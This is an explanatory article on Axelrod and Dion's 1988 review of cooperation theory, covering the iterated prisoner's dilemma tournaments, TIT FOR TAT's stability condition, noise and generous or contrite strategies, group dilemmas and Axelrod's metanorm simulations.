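# Axelrod and Dion's 1988 review "The Further Evolution of Cooperation"

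## The original model and what the 1988 review set out to do

The political scientist Robert Axelrod and Douglas Dion, then a graduate student at the University of Michigan, published *The Further Evolution of Cooperation* in *Science* on December 9, 1988 (pp. 1385–1390). The article reviews research on when self-interested parties cooperate without an authority to make them. Axelrod (1984) had argued in *The Evolution of Cooperation* that reciprocity can be enough. If each party returns cooperation for cooperation and defection for defection, and the two are likely enough to meet again, neither gains by exploiting the other.

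By 1988 other researchers had looked for reciprocity among people and animals, and had examined which assumptions mattered in the model behind *The Evolution of Cooperation*. Axelrod and Dion reviewed both kinds of work. Axelrod referred readers to the review in a 1992 commentary in *Current Contents*, and Axelrod (2000) still called it the last comprehensive review, when the book was gaining more than 300 citations a year.

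### The game

The prisoner's dilemma is a game for two players, each of whom must cooperate or defect without knowing what the other will do. If both cooperate, each gets the reward, R. If both defect, each gets the punishment, P. If only one defects, the defector gets the temptation payoff, T, and the cooperator gets the sucker's payoff, S. Axelrod used T = 5, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0. Defecting therefore scores 5 instead of 3 against a cooperator, and 1 instead of 0 against a defector. Defection is better whatever the other player does, so two players who see this end up with 1 point each when they could have had 3.

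The formal definition has two parts. The payoffs must rank T > R > P > S, and R must exceed the average of T and S, so that two players cannot do as well by taking turns exploiting each other. (With Axelrod's numbers, turn-taking averages 2.5 points a round and steady cooperation 3.)

Players cannot escape this dilemma in a single game. In the iterated prisoner's dilemma, the same two players meet repeatedly, so a move made now can change how the other player behaves later. A strategy is a complete rule for choosing each move from the history so far. ALL D, for example, always defects. TIT FOR TAT cooperates on the first move and then repeats the other player's previous move.

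Axelrod deliberately kept the setting simple. The players cannot make binding promises, leave the interaction, or learn how the other player has treated anyone else. They also need not be rational or even conscious. A strategy can be a habit, an office procedure or an inherited response in a bacterium, so biologists could use the model as readily as political scientists.

When the future matters enough, no strategy for this game is best against every opponent. The best reply to ALL D is to defect every time, but the best reply to a player who cooperates until the first defection and then defects forever is never to defect. These replies require different opening moves, and a player who has just met a stranger cannot know which one is right.

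### The tournaments

To find a good strategy, Axelrod invited game theorists to submit computer programs to a first tournament, and he received fourteen entries from five academic disciplines. Each program played games of 200 rounds against every other entry, a copy of itself, and RANDOM, a program that cooperated at random half the time. Axelrod ran the round robin five times to get more stable scores. TIT FOR TAT, submitted by Anatol Rapoport of the University of Toronto, was the simplest program and won, with an average of 504 points a game. For comparison, two players who always cooperated would score 600 each, and two who never cooperated would score 200 each.

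Axelrod then circulated the results, with an analysis of what had worked, and called for new entries. Sixty-two arrived from six countries, most of them from computer hobbyists. The entrants no longer knew how long a game would last. The rules gave each round a 0.00346 chance of being the last, but in practice Axelrod drew five game lengths beforehand (63, 77, 151, 156 and 308 rounds) and used the same five for every pair. Although all the entrants knew that TIT FOR TAT had won the first tournament, only Rapoport submitted it, and it won again.

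Axelrod attributed TIT FOR TAT's wins in the two tournaments to four traits. One is that it is *nice*, meaning it is never the first to defect. In the first tournament, the eight nice entries took the top eight places, averaging between 472 and 504 points, while the best of the other entries averaged 401. In the second, fourteen of the top fifteen entries were nice, compared with only one of the bottom fifteen.

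TIT FOR TAT is also *provocable*, meaning that it answers a defection at once. The case for this trait comes from the results of TIT FOR TWO TATS, which defects only after two defections in a row. It would have won the first tournament if anyone had entered it. The biologist John Maynard Smith entered it in the second, and it finished twenty-fourth. By then the field included programs such as TESTER, which defected on its first move and, if the other program did not retaliate, went on to defect every other round. TIT FOR TWO TATS never retaliated, because TESTER never defected twice in a row against it.

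TIT FOR TAT is *forgiving*, in that it retaliates only once for each defection. The lowest-scoring nice entry in the first tournament, FRIEDMAN, defected forever after its opponent's first defection. TIT FOR TAT's forgiveness has limits, as its game against JOSS shows. JOSS copied TIT FOR TAT but slipped in an unprovoked defection about one time in ten. The first such defection set off alternating retaliations, and the second, on round 25, locked both programs into mutual defection for the remaining 175 rounds. TIT FOR TAT ended with 236 points and JOSS with 241, both very low scores.

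The last trait is being *clear*. An opponent can quickly work out what TIT FOR TAT does and see that cooperating with it is worthwhile.

A tournament's result depends on which programs enter, so Axelrod tried varying the mix. He recalculated the second tournament six times, each time giving one part of the competition five times its real weight. TIT FOR TAT won five of these and came second in the other. He also ran an ecological simulation, in which a program's share of each new generation was proportional to its current share times its average score against the current mix. No new programs could enter. By the fiftieth generation, the bottom third of the field had almost vanished. HARRINGTON, the only program in the top fifteen that was not nice, grew for about 200 generations by exploiting weak programs, then died out once they were gone. TIT FOR TAT never lost its lead, and after 1,000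 generations it was still growing faster than any other program.

This is good evidence that TIT FOR TAT was a strong entry in that field, but weaker evidence that it had to win. In *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament*, Knight, Campbell and colleagues (2025) got the entries' surviving code running again and replayed the tournament 25,000 times with the original game lengths. TIT FOR TAT won about 63 percent of the runs. Otto Borufsen's program, a more elaborate version of TIT FOR TAT with rules for escaping cycles of retaliation and for giving up on hostile opponents, won about 31 percent. Knight and colleagues also added newer strategies to the field, and concluded that the original set of entries was especially favorable to TIT FOR TAT.

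### When TIT FOR TAT can hold its own

Axelrod called a strategy *collectively stable* if, when everyone uses it, no lone newcomer with a different strategy can do better than the residents do with one another. Such a strategy is a Nash equilibrium with itself. Whether TIT FOR TAT is collectively stable depends on w, the probability that the same two players meet for another round, which Axelrod called the shadow of the future. In the book, w also accounts for impatience, since a player who discounts later payoffs behaves much like one who may not be around to collect them.

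A payoff one round ahead counts for w times its face value, a payoff two rounds ahead for w², and so on. One point in every round is therefore worth 1 + w + w² + … = 1/(1 − w) in total.

The newcomer's problem is simpler than it looks. TIT FOR TAT reacts only to the last move, so the best reply in a given position is also the best reply every time that position comes back. That leaves repeating patterns of at most two moves. The newcomer can cooperate always, which does exactly as well as the residents do. It can defect always, or it can alternate, starting with a defection. (Alternating from a cooperative start never beats both steady cooperation and alternation from a defection.) The totals are:

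- always cooperating: R/(1 − w)
- ALL D: T + wP/(1 − w)
- alternating: (T + wS)/(1 − w²)

ALL D does no better than cooperating when R/(1 − w) ≥ T + wP/(1 − w). Multiplying through by 1 − w gives R ≥ T − w(T − P), or w ≥ (T − R)/(T − P). Alternation does no better when R/(1 − w) ≥ (T + wS)/(1 − w²). Multiplying by 1 − w² gives R(1 + w) ≥ T + wS, or w ≥ (T − R)/(R − S). TIT FOR TAT has to withstand both, so the full condition is

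w ≥ max[(T − R)/(R − S), (T − R)/(T − P)].

In both fractions the numerator is what a defection gains on the spot. With the standard payoffs they come to 2/3 and 1/2, so TIT FOR TAT is collectively stable when the chance of another round is at least 2/3. Here are the totals on either side of that line:

| Strategy played against TIT FOR TAT | Total at w = 0.9 | Total at w = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | 30 | 4.3 |
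| ALL D | 14 | 5.4 |
| Alternate defection and cooperation | 26.3 | 5.5 |

The book prints 6.2 for the last entry, but its own formula gives 5.5, which doesn't change the ranking. At w = 0.9 a defector gives up a long run of 3s for one 5, but at w = 0.3 that run is likely to be short. Alternation is the best reply to TIT FOR TAT for any w between 1/4 and 2/3, and below 1/4 constant defection does better.

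The condition shows that reciprocity can last once everyone practices it, but not how it gets started. Starting is difficult because a lone cooperator among constant defectors only loses points, which makes ALL D collectively stable at every value of w. Axelrod's solution was to let the newcomers arrive in small clusters and deal partly with one another.

In the 1988 article, Axelrod and Dion twice mistakenly describe the shadow of the future as the probability that the game will end. Taken literally, that would reverse the condition for cooperation, making it most secure between players about to part for good. Elsewhere they correctly use w as the probability that the game continues, and their argument only makes sense on that reading.

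### Seven assumptions

In a note in his 1984 book, Axelrod listed extensions of the model that he thought worth trying, including games with other payoffs, groups of more than two players, and uncertainty about what the other player had done. By 1988 there was enough work on these and other variations for "The Further Evolution of Cooperation" to review them one by one and examine how dropping each original assumption affects cooperation.

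| Assumption in the original model | Change that researchers studied | Axelrod and Dion's verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Players meet in pairs | Groups in which each choice affects everyone | Cooperation is harder to sustain as the group grows |
| Two choices, made at the same moment | Options to leave or to expel a defector; moves made in turn | Extra options can support cooperation |
| Fixed prisoner's dilemma payoffs | Chicken and other payoffs | The approach extends to related games, but the payoffs affect which strategies do well |
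| No noise | Mistakes in making or perceiving a move | Generosity prevents needless conflict but invites exploitation |
| Uncertain ending | A last round that both players know | Strict logic rules cooperation out; modest changes to the assumptions bring it back |
| Population dynamics: newcomers arrive one strategy at a time | Several kinds of newcomer at once; stricter tests of stability | No strategy without a random element resists every combination of newcomers |
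| Clustering: newcomers meet one another more often than chance would allow | Other ways of structuring a population | Clusters help cooperation to start |

Most of the debate was about noise, groups and population dynamics. The work on payoffs, games with a known end and the order of moves is quicker to describe.

The usual alternative to the prisoner's dilemma is Chicken, in which mutual defection is the worst outcome for both sides, as it can be in a strike or an international crisis. The ranking becomes T > R > S > P. A population of constant defectors is no longer stable, because anyone who cooperates gets S instead of P. Threatening retaliation also becomes more awkward, because a player now does worse by retaliating against a determined defector than by cooperating. Raymond Dacey and Norman Pendegraft studied the question of payoffs with their own tournament in *The optimality of tit-for-tat*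 (1988).

If both players know which round is the last, neither has a reason to cooperate in it, because there are no later rounds in which the other could retaliate. Both can foresee this, so the threat of retaliation is also empty in the next-to-last round, and the same reasoning, called backward induction, extends back to the first move. People do not seem to play this way. Entrants in Axelrod's first tournament knew that games lasted 200 rounds, yet programs that cooperated until the last few moves took the top places. By 1988, economists had found some ways around the argument. David Kreps, Paul Milgrom, John Roberts and Robert Wilson showed in 1982 that if each player thinks there is a small chance the other is playing TIT FOR TAT, both can sensibly cooperate until near the end. Abraham Neyman showed in 1985 that cooperation can also survive if the players' strategies are too simple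 to count the rounds.

Simultaneous choice does not suit much of what the model is meant to describe, because favors usually go one way at a time. Axelrod noted in 1984 that reciprocity can also be stable when players take turns, if w is high enough. When helping costs A, being helped is worth B, and either player is equally likely to need help next, the threshold is 2A/(A + B). The 1988 review drew on work by Kondo for the same variation. Park (2022), in *Cooperation in alternating interactions with memory constraints*, found that cooperation still evolves under a wide range of conditions when players alternate. When players make errors, however, cooperation requires different strategies from those that work in simultaneous play, and none of them is evolutionarily stable.

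Sun, Su and Wang (2025), in *Direct reciprocity in asynchronous interactions*, let the players' moves also alter their environment, so that defection could leave less to share later. In their simulations, taking turns generally lowered the rate of cooperation compared with simultaneous play. Earlier studies, which held the environment fixed, had found little difference between the two. However, taking turns could produce more cooperation when a defection on the latest move always left the environment poor and a cooperative move after an earlier defection restored it only some of the time.

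## Noise: what happens to reciprocity when players make mistakes

In the original model, every move comes out as intended and the other player sees it correctly. In real dealings, either can go wrong. In 1983 a South Korean airliner strayed into Soviet airspace and the Soviets shot it down, killing all 269 people aboard. Cold War tension then rose sharply for a short time. Van Lange, Ouwerkerk and Tazelaar (2002), in *How to Overcome the Detrimental Effects of Noise in Social Interaction*, take this example from Axelrod's later work to show how a mistake can lead to further conflict.

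### Kinds of error

Axelrod and Dion count several kinds of error as noise. In *misimplementation*, a player means to cooperate but defects, or the reverse. The wrong move changes both players' payoffs, and the player who made it usually knows it was a mistake. In *misperception*, a player makes the intended move but the other player misreads it, and neither knows about the error. A *noisy channel* garbles information about the move before it reaches the other player, which leaves that player in much the same position as misperception does.

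*Random payoffs* disrupt reciprocity less directly. A player who can infer the other's move only from its results may mistake bad luck for a defection. Evans and Sesmero tested this in a laboratory in *Noisy Payoffs in Prisoner's Dilemma* and found less cooperation than with fixed payoffs. Their evidence suggests that players misjudged each other's moves more often, which made it harder to direct retaliation at actual defectors.

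Axelrod and Dion also make the odd remark that misperception makes no difference in game-theoretic terms if a player has no information that would separate a misperceived move from a real one. This is true in the narrow sense that noise adds no new strategies, because a player who cannot tell the two apart has to answer both in the same way. But noise changes what the existing strategies earn. Without noise, two players who cooperate until they see a defection and then defect forever will cooperate for the whole game. If each has a 1 percent chance of misreading each move, then after about 50 rounds on average one of them will mistake cooperation for defection, and cooperation will end. Axelrod (2000), in *On Six Advances in Cooperation Theory*, gave this as a reason to avoid permanent retaliation.

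Errors that look like choices can change which strategies form an equilibrium, meaning that neither player gains by switching alone. Fudenberg, Rand and Dreber, in *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive*, studied a game with a 7/8 chance of another round and a 1/8 chance that any intended move would flip. Players saw each other's actual moves but not the intentions behind them. Constant defection was the only equilibrium when cooperating gave the other player only 1.5 times what it cost. Without errors, a threat of permanent retaliation could have sustained cooperation at the same payoffs, since that requires only a 2/3 chance of another round.

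### TIT FOR TAT against itself

Molander (1985), in *The Optimal Level of Generosity in a Selfish, Uncertain Environment*, showed that noise badly damages TIT FOR TAT however rare the errors are. Suppose A and B both play TIT FOR TAT and are cooperating when A defects by accident. In the next round, B copies the defection while A copies B's earlier cooperation. They keep taking turns to defect until another error occurs, which is as likely to lead to mutual defection as to restore mutual cooperation.

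To see where this ends up, follow a single move. B copies A's first move in round two, A copies B's copy in round three, and so on. B's first move starts a second chain of the same kind, and the two chains never mix. Let e be the probability that a move flips. The chance that a chain stands at cooperation in round t is then

1/2 + (1 − 2e)^t / 2.

For any e strictly between 0 and 1, the second term shrinks toward zero. In the long run, each player cooperates half the time, independently of the other's move in that round. Mutual cooperation, mutual defection and the two kinds of one-sided defection are then equally common, so each player averages (3 + 1 + 5 + 0)/4 = 2.25 points a round, the same as if both chose their moves by coin toss.

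If the game went on long enough, mistakes would lower the average score of two TIT FOR TAT players to 2.25 points a round, and the error rate affects only how quickly this happens. Over 200 rounds, they would average about 2.46 points a round at 1 percent noise and 2.90 at 0.1 percent. Glynatsi (2017), in *Another side of Tit For Tat*, checked the long-run result by simulating 500-round matches at many noise levels. Two TIT FOR TAT players scored about the same as TIT FOR TAT paired with a random player.

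### How much to forgive

Molander's remedy was some unconditional generosity. A generous TIT FOR TAT answers cooperation with cooperation, but after a defection it still cooperates with some probability g. After an accidental defection, the players retaliate in turn only until one of them cooperates instead. With g = 1/3 and rare errors, each accident leads to an average of about three defections, counting the accident itself. At 1 percent noise each player therefore cooperates about 97 percent of the time, and the average payoff rises from 2.25 to about 2.97.

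Generosity also makes defection more attractive to the other player. A player who deliberately defects once and then returns to cooperation gains 2 points immediately, getting 5 instead of 3. In the next round the generous player retaliates with probability 1 − g, and the defector, now cooperating, gets 0 instead of 3. The expected loss is 3(1 − g), so an occasional defection raises the defector's score if g is more than 1/3. A constant defector gets 5 points whenever the generous player forgives and 1 point otherwise, an average of 1 + 4g. That is more than the 3 points from steady cooperation only if g is more than 1/2.

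| Generosity (g) | Average for two such players at 1% noise | ALL D's average against it, without noise | Gain from one deliberate defection, without noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (TIT FOR TAT) | 2.25 | 1.00 | −1.0 |
| 0.1 | 2.91 | 1.40 | −0.7 |
| 1/3 | 2.97 | 2.33 | 0 |
| 1/2 | 2.98 | 3.00 | +0.5 |
| 1 (always cooperate) | 2.99 | 5.00 | +2.0 |

Forgiving one defection in ten recovers almost 90 percent of the payoff lost to noise. Forgiving more than one in three adds very little and invites exploitation. This limit of 1/3 assumes that players care about the next round as much as this one (w = 1). It falls to about 0.26 at w = 0.9, and to zero at w = 2/3, where TIT FOR TAT is only just collectively stable. Noise lowers the limit a little further, because a deliberate defection can pass for an accident and a retaliation can fail by mistake.

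### Why TIT FOR TAT could still win a noisy tournament

TIT FOR TAT did better in the tournaments that Axelrod and Dion cited. When Axelrod reran the first tournament with a 1 percent chance of misperceiving the other player's last move, TIT FOR TAT still came first. In a tournament that Donninger ran with 10 percent noise, it came sixth out of 21.

This is consistent with Molander's result, which concerns TIT FOR TAT playing itself in a very long game. In the first tournament, TIT FOR TAT played itself in only one of its fifteen games, and that game lasted 200 rounds. Its score depended more on its games against other programs. If a partner overlooks a single defection, an accidental one does no lasting damage to either player. Noise also hurts TIT FOR TAT's competitors, some of them worse, and a program can lose many points and still finish first if the others lose more. At 10 percent noise,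 a short game gives almost no protection, because two TIT FOR TAT players come close to their long-run average within about ten rounds.

Nobody can now check Axelrod's noisy rerun of the first tournament, because the tournament's code is lost. The blog Un peu de math tried to rebuild the tournament from descriptions of the entries. In the rebuilt version, TIT FOR TAT came eighth of fifteen even without noise, so it differs too much from the original to show how noise would have affected the original results.

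### The second tournament with noise

The Fortran code for the second tournament's entries survives on *Coping With Noise* (1996), a web page from the University of Michigan Center for the Study of Complex Systems that accompanies a chapter by Axelrod. Knight and colleagues changed the code just enough for modern compilers to accept it, then called the original functions from Python, so they did not have to guess what any program was supposed to do.

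Without noise, Knight and colleagues' reruns mostly agreed with the published ranking. Forty of the 63 programs (the 62 entries and RANDOM) changed rank, usually by no more than three places. The main exception near the top was Danny Champion's program, which fell from second to twelfth. Knight and colleagues found that a bug kept it from resetting its count of the other player's cooperative moves when a new match began. They corrected the bug, but it is unclear whether it had affected Axelrod's results.

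TIT FOR TAT also usually stayed in first place when more strategies were added. Knight and colleagues calculated what would have happened if any one, two, three or four of 209 newer strategies had entered, a total of almost 79 million tournaments. TIT FOR TAT won about 85 percent of those with one newcomer and 61 percent of those with three, its worst result.

When each intended move had a 1 percent chance of flipping, TIT FOR TAT fell from first place to 28th of 63. The winner was k65r (the program's function name in the code), which had originally finished 47th. Champion's program dropped to 44th, while Borufsen's, which had rules for getting out of cycles of retaliation, stayed in the top ten.

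With noise, average cooperation fell from 75 to 65 percent of moves. Programs that cooperated less than their opponents generally scored better, and the most forgiving programs did not do best. TIT FOR TAT cooperated 70 percent of the time, while the winner cooperated only 61 percent. Even the entry that defects forever after one defection rose from 52nd to 40th. A likely reason is that many of the entries stopped cooperating after a few accidental defections, and continuing to cooperate with them only lost points.

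Knight and colleagues point out that the test is somewhat unfair, since many entrants would have planned for errors if the rules had mentioned them. They also did not add a generous TIT FOR TAT to this noisy field, so the result is evidence against strict reciprocity but provides little evidence about Molander's cure. They came closer to testing generosity in a tournament without noise, where they added strategies from Stewart and Plotkin's 2012 tournament to the original entries. A generous strategy came first and Borufsen's program second. Another generous strategy, a version of TIT FOR TAT that forgave one defection in three, came third, and TIT FOR TAT itself came fourth.

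In their largest tournament, with 272 strategies, TIT FOR TAT came 57th without noise, 70th at 1 percent noise and 69th at 5 percent. The wider field had already removed most of its advantage, and noise made only a modest further difference. Without noise, strategies that researchers had tuned by computer search took most of the top places. Some of the old entries did surprisingly well when there was noise, with k65r finishing fifth at 1 percent.

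### Generosity, contrition and Pavlov

Bendor, Kramer and Stout (1991), in *When in Doubt*, ran a noisy tournament to look for strategies that could cope with errors. TIT FOR TAT did rather poorly, while strategies that cooperated more than their partners were quite effective. Knight and colleagues found nearly the opposite pattern in their noisy rerun. The two results are compatible if generosity raises a strategy's score against partners that return to cooperation when given the chance and lowers it against the rest.

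*How to Cope with Noise in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Wu and Axelrod, 1995) used tournaments, ecological simulation and mathematical analysis to compare three remedies for misimplementation. Generous TIT FOR TAT was highly effective when the other players had not adapted to noise, but a *contrite* TIT FOR TAT was even more effective when they had.

Contrition means accepting retaliation for one's own mistake without striking back. Suppose A and B are both contrite and A defects by accident. In the next round B retaliates but A cooperates, and then both cooperate again. Each player scores 5 points over the two rounds affected, instead of 6. At 1 percent noise, a contrite pair would therefore average about 2.98 points a round, slightly more than a pair that forgives one defection in three. A contrite player also keeps retaliating against a constant defector, because it holds back only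 after its own mistakes.

However, contrition depends on knowing who made the mistake. If B misperceives a cooperative move as a defection, A has nothing to be sorry for and sees B's retaliation as unprovoked. A then retaliates in turn, and the feud is under way just as it would be with plain TIT FOR TAT. Generosity works for both kinds of error, since it does not require anyone to know what went wrong. (This is also a practical reason to reject the review's claim that misperception makes no difference.)

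The third remedy, *Pavlov*, drops reciprocity. It repeats its last move after a payoff of 5 or 3 and switches after a payoff of 1 or 0, a rule also called win-stay, lose-shift. If one of two Pavlov players defects by accident, the defector gets 5 and defects again, while the other gets 0 and switches to defection. Both then get 1, so both switch back to cooperation. Each error lowers each player's total by 2.5 points on average, so at 1 percent noise they each score about 2.95 points a round.

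Kraines and Kraines (1993), in *Learning to cooperate with Pavlov*, argued that strategies in the Pavlov family lead to mutual cooperation against a wide variety of opponents. Nowak and Sigmund (1993), in *A strategy of win-stay, lose-shift*, reported that Pavlov was unexpectedly successful in evolutionary simulations with mutation and selection. Wu and Axelrod nevertheless concluded that Pavlov was not robust.

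Pavlov does badly against ALL D. Under the tournament payoffs, it gets 0 and switches to defection, then gets 1 and switches back to cooperation, and the cycle repeats. ALL D alternates between 5 and 1 points and averages 3, which is what two cooperators each earn without noise. Pavlov is good at restoring cooperation with other Pavlov players, a great advantage once it is common, but in a mixed tournament it also keeps returning to cooperation with opponents that always defect.

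### Experiments with people

Computer tournaments cannot show which strategies people use. Van Lange and colleagues had participants decide how many coins to give a partner whose choices followed a program. One version of the partner gave back as many coins as it had received in the previous round, and the other gave one more. The experimenters introduced only *negative* noise, which made an outcome worse for the recipient than the giver had intended, because they expected it to cause the most misunderstanding.

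Noise reduced cooperation when the partner reciprocated strictly, but the generous partner's extra coin overcame this effect. With noise, people cooperated more with the generous partner than with the strict one. This is direct evidence that modest generosity can lead people, and not only tournament programs, to cooperate. But the partner was a program, so the experiment does not show that people would choose to be generous themselves.

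Fudenberg and colleagues had 384 people play repeated games with one another for money, at error rates of 1/8, 1/16 and zero. Players were told when an error had flipped their own move, but not when one had flipped the other player's. Cooperating gave the other player 1.5 to 4 times what it cost the cooperator. At an error rate of 1/8, people cooperated in 49 to 61 percent of rounds when the payoffs allowed a cooperative equilibrium, compared with 32 percent when they did not.

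Errors made people slower to retaliate. In the noisy games that could support cooperation, between 63 and 77 percent of people still cooperated in the round after their partner's first defection. In comparable games without errors, only 13 to 42 percent did. The most common cooperative strategies included TIT FOR TWO TATS and others that waited for a second or third defection before responding. Relatively few people played TIT FOR TAT. Waiting was sensible in the noisy games because a single defection was often an accident, although the same patience had let programs such as TESTER exploit TIT FOR TWO TATS in Axelrod's second tournament.

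Moderate noise also harmed cooperation less than Molander's result might suggest. At the highest benefit from cooperation, people adjusted to noise up to a point, cooperating 78 percent of the time without errors, 82 percent at an error rate of 1/16 and 59 percent at 1/8. Many still played ALL D in every version of the game, even where it earned less than cooperative strategies. Fudenberg and colleagues took this as a sign that these players had not fully learned how others were playing.

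Axelrod later came to think noise was a bigger problem than it had seemed in 1984. In a 2012 retrospective, *Launching "The Evolution of Cooperation"*, he admitted having missed a "basic flaw in simple reciprocity", which some generosity or contrition could repair. This is a little unfair to the 1984 book, which had tested noise and even suggested adding generosity. But TIT FOR TAT came first again when he reran the tournament with noise, so he had little reason to suspect how badly two TIT FOR TAT players could do together.

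## More than two players, and the choice of partners

TIT FOR TAT discourages defection by making the defector's next round worse. With two players this is simple, because retaliation affects only the player who defected. In a group that shares the results of everyone's choices, a player can retaliate only by withholding cooperation from everybody, including those who have always cooperated. Those cooperators may then retaliate too.

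### Reciprocity in a group

In an N-player prisoner's dilemma, each player makes one choice that affects the whole group. For example, ten players might each decide whether to contribute to a common project. Each contributor loses 1 point but gives 0.5 points to each of the ten players, including themselves. Whatever the others do, contributing leaves a player half a point worse off than not contributing. But if all ten contribute, each earns 10 × 0.5 − 1 = 4 points, and if nobody does, each earns 0.

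Repetition can sustain cooperation here too. Suppose each player contributes in the first round, and afterwards only if all nine others contributed in the round before. A player who defects gets 4.5 points once and then nothing. Contributing every time is worth 4/(1 − w), which is at least 4.5 whenever w ≥ 1/9. The threat is then strong enough to deter defection, but a single defector or a single mistake ends cooperation for everyone. At 1 percent noise, the first mistake comes after about ten rounds on average.

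In *Anarchy and Cooperation* (1976), the political theorist Michael Taylor worked out when such arrangements can last. Conditional cooperation can be an equilibrium in a large group if the players care enough about the future. Some players may even defect throughout, but then each conditional cooperator must cooperate only if all the other conditional cooperators do. The ten-player game shows why. If everyone would tolerate one defector, each player would want to be that defector and earn 4.5 points a round instead of 4. Once one player defects, the other nine have a reason to keep contributing, because one more defection would end the project. The game doesn't determine which player gets to be the defector.

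Joshi (1987), in *Evolution of cooperation by reciprocation within structured demes*, asked how reciprocity could spread among defectors in groups of different sizes. With more than two players, TIT FOR TAT becomes a range of strategies. The softest continues to cooperate if at least one other player does, and the hardest only if all the others do. Joshi found that the hardest version can take over a population, but the share of the population it needs at the start rises with group size.

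In the contribution game, the share of hard reciprocators needed to outscore constant defectors rises with group size. If groups form at random, hard reciprocators gain only in groups without a single defector, and large groups of that kind are rare. At w = 0.9, hard reciprocators must make up 33 percent of the population for groups of three, 62 percent for groups of ten and 88 percent for groups of fifty. The share rises even though a contribution benefits more people in a larger group.

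### Free riding and foul dealing

The philosopher Philip Pettit thought reciprocity had a deeper problem in some groups. In *Free Riding and Foul Dealing* (1986), he distinguished two kinds of lone defector in a group of cooperators. A *free rider* enjoys the benefits without contributing, but the others are still better off than if everyone defected. A *foul dealer* leaves some of them worse off than if everyone defected. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* entry, Pettit's main example of foul dealing is a group that agrees to disarm. A single member who keeps weapons can subjugate the rest, who would have been safer if nobody had disarmed.

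The two-player prisoner's dilemma always involves foul dealing, because S is less than P. A player therefore does better by retaliating against a steady defector than by cooperating, which makes the threat of retaliation easy to believe.

In free riding, by contrast, one of the ten players stops contributing and the other nine still earn 9 × 0.5 − 1 = 3.5 points each. If they all stop in response, they earn 0, so Pettit argued that retaliating would be irrational. A would-be free rider can see this too and won't be deterred by the threat of retaliation.

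This is a good argument against the nine retaliating as a group, but it leaves out what each of them would do alone. Any one of them who stops contributing while the other eight continue gets 4 points instead of 3.5, so contributions may dwindle without anyone deciding to punish the free rider. Retaliation can also benefit the nine if it works. Each of them loses 3.5 points in one round of general defection, then gains 0.5 points in every later round from the tenth player's contribution. They gain overall if w is more than 7/8, provided that the free rider reforms and all ten manage to start contributing again together.

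One of Axelrod and Dion's other answers to Pettit was that the remaining cooperators can form a coalition and carry on without the defector. They cited Peter Fader and John Hauser, who had run a tournament in which programs set prices for three competing firms. Even when one firm undercut the other two, those two could do better by cooperating with each other than by giving up on cooperation. They could do this without communicating, and strategies that encouraged such implicit coalitions tended to do well.

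In the ten-player game, any three or more contributors benefit from forming a coalition. In a coalition of three, each member earns 0.5 points, while each of the seven players outside earns 1.5. The coalition therefore keeps the project going but gives no one a reason to join. It avoids the problem Pettit raised, that retaliation would be irrational, only because its members do not retaliate.

### Metanorms

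Axelrod and Dion's other answer was a punishment that affects only the defector. This creates a new free-rider problem, because the punisher bears the burden of punishing while the whole group benefits. In *An Evolutionary Approach to Norms* (1986), Axelrod proposed that a *metanorm*, a norm of punishing those who fail to punish defectors, could solve this problem. He gave the example of a Soviet gas pipeline in the early 1980s. The United States asked its allies to stop supplying parts for it and, when they refused, imposed sanctions on foreign companies that defied the ban.

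Axelrod first simulated punishment without a metanorm. Each of 20 players had four opportunities to defect in a generation. A player who defected gained 3 points, and each of the other 19 lost 1. The others all had the same probability of seeing the defection. This probability varied from one opportunity to the next, and the player knew it before deciding whether to defect. Anyone who saw the defection could punish it, in which case the defector lost 9 points and the punisher lost 2.

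A strategy consisted of two numbers. *Boldness* was the highest chance of being seen at which the player would still defect. *Vengefulness* was the probability that the player would punish a defection it saw. Both started at random values, the players with the highest scores had the most offspring, and mutations occasionally introduced new strategies.

In all five runs, boldness fell at first, because defectors who were punished lost points. Vengefulness then tended to fall, because punishers lost 2 points and got nothing back. Once few punishers remained, defecting was safe again. After 100 generations, two runs had ended in widespread defection, two had little boldness and little vengefulness, and one had a partial norm against defecting.

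Axelrod then let players punish anyone who saw a defection and did nothing. The punished player again lost 9 points and the punisher lost 2. A player's vengefulness applied equally to defectors and to those who failed to punish them. Players now had a selfish reason to punish, and all five runs ended with high vengefulness and very little defection. Axelrod noted that the norm would still collapse if the population started with too little vengefulness.

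Five runs of 100 generations are limited evidence. Galán and Izquierdo (2005), in *Appearances Can Be Deceiving*, rebuilt both models and ran each 1,000 times for up to a million generations. They confirmed that the norm collapses without a metanorm. With the metanorm, they found a norm against defecting in almost every run after 100 generations, as Axelrod had. But when the runs continued, the norm usually collapsed, and the population's starting state made no difference in the long run.

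The norm fails because it makes defection so rare. When boldness is very low, the only defections left are those that hardly anyone is likely to see. A player who sees one and ignores it is also unlikely to be caught, so players have little reason to lose points by punishing. For long stretches nobody defects at all, and vengefulness can drift downward without affecting anyone's score. If vengefulness is low enough when someone next defects, defection spreads.

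The collapse came sooner when Galán and Izquierdo made small changes to the model. One was cutting the mutation rate from 1 percent to 0.1 percent, which gave vengefulness more time to drift. Another was cutting the points lost by punishing non-punishers, and by being punished for not punishing, to a tenth. These smaller losses seem more realistic than those in Axelrod's version, where a player could gain at most 3 points a round from defecting but could in principle lose 3,078 for failing to punish. Other reasonable rules for choosing which players reproduce also changed the results, and under one of them collapse was almost certain.

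Oddly, raising the temptation to defect from 3 to 10 made the norm last in almost all runs. More players defected, so those who failed to punish them were easier to catch.

Metanorms are a much weaker answer to Pettit than they seemed in 1988, although the model does not specify how long a generation is in real life, so a norm that survives for 100 of them might still count as a success. Galán and Izquierdo also point out that nobody had the computing power for their test in 1986. Metanorms may also depend on who knows whom. In *Axelrod's Metanorm Games on Networks*, Galán, Łatek and Mussavi Rizi (2011) placed 50 players on networks where a player could punish a non-punisher only if linked to both the non-punisher and the defector. Their analysis suggested that, for a given number of contacts per player, norms did better in networks where more of a player's contacts also knew one another.

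### Leaving the group

In the original model, players cannot choose whom they play. Researchers relaxed this restriction in several ways. *Exit* lets a player leave, and *ostracism* lets the others expel a player who wants to stay. In *assortative meeting*, cooperators meet each other more often than they would by chance, which can happen without anyone choosing a partner. Axelrod and Dion thought that exit and ostracism did not change Axelrod's conclusions.

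Letting players leave could easily make things worse. If anyone in the earlier ten-player game with one defector could leave for a safe 4 points elsewhere, the nine contributors, who earn 3.5, should go, while the defector, who earns 4.5, should stay until they have gone.

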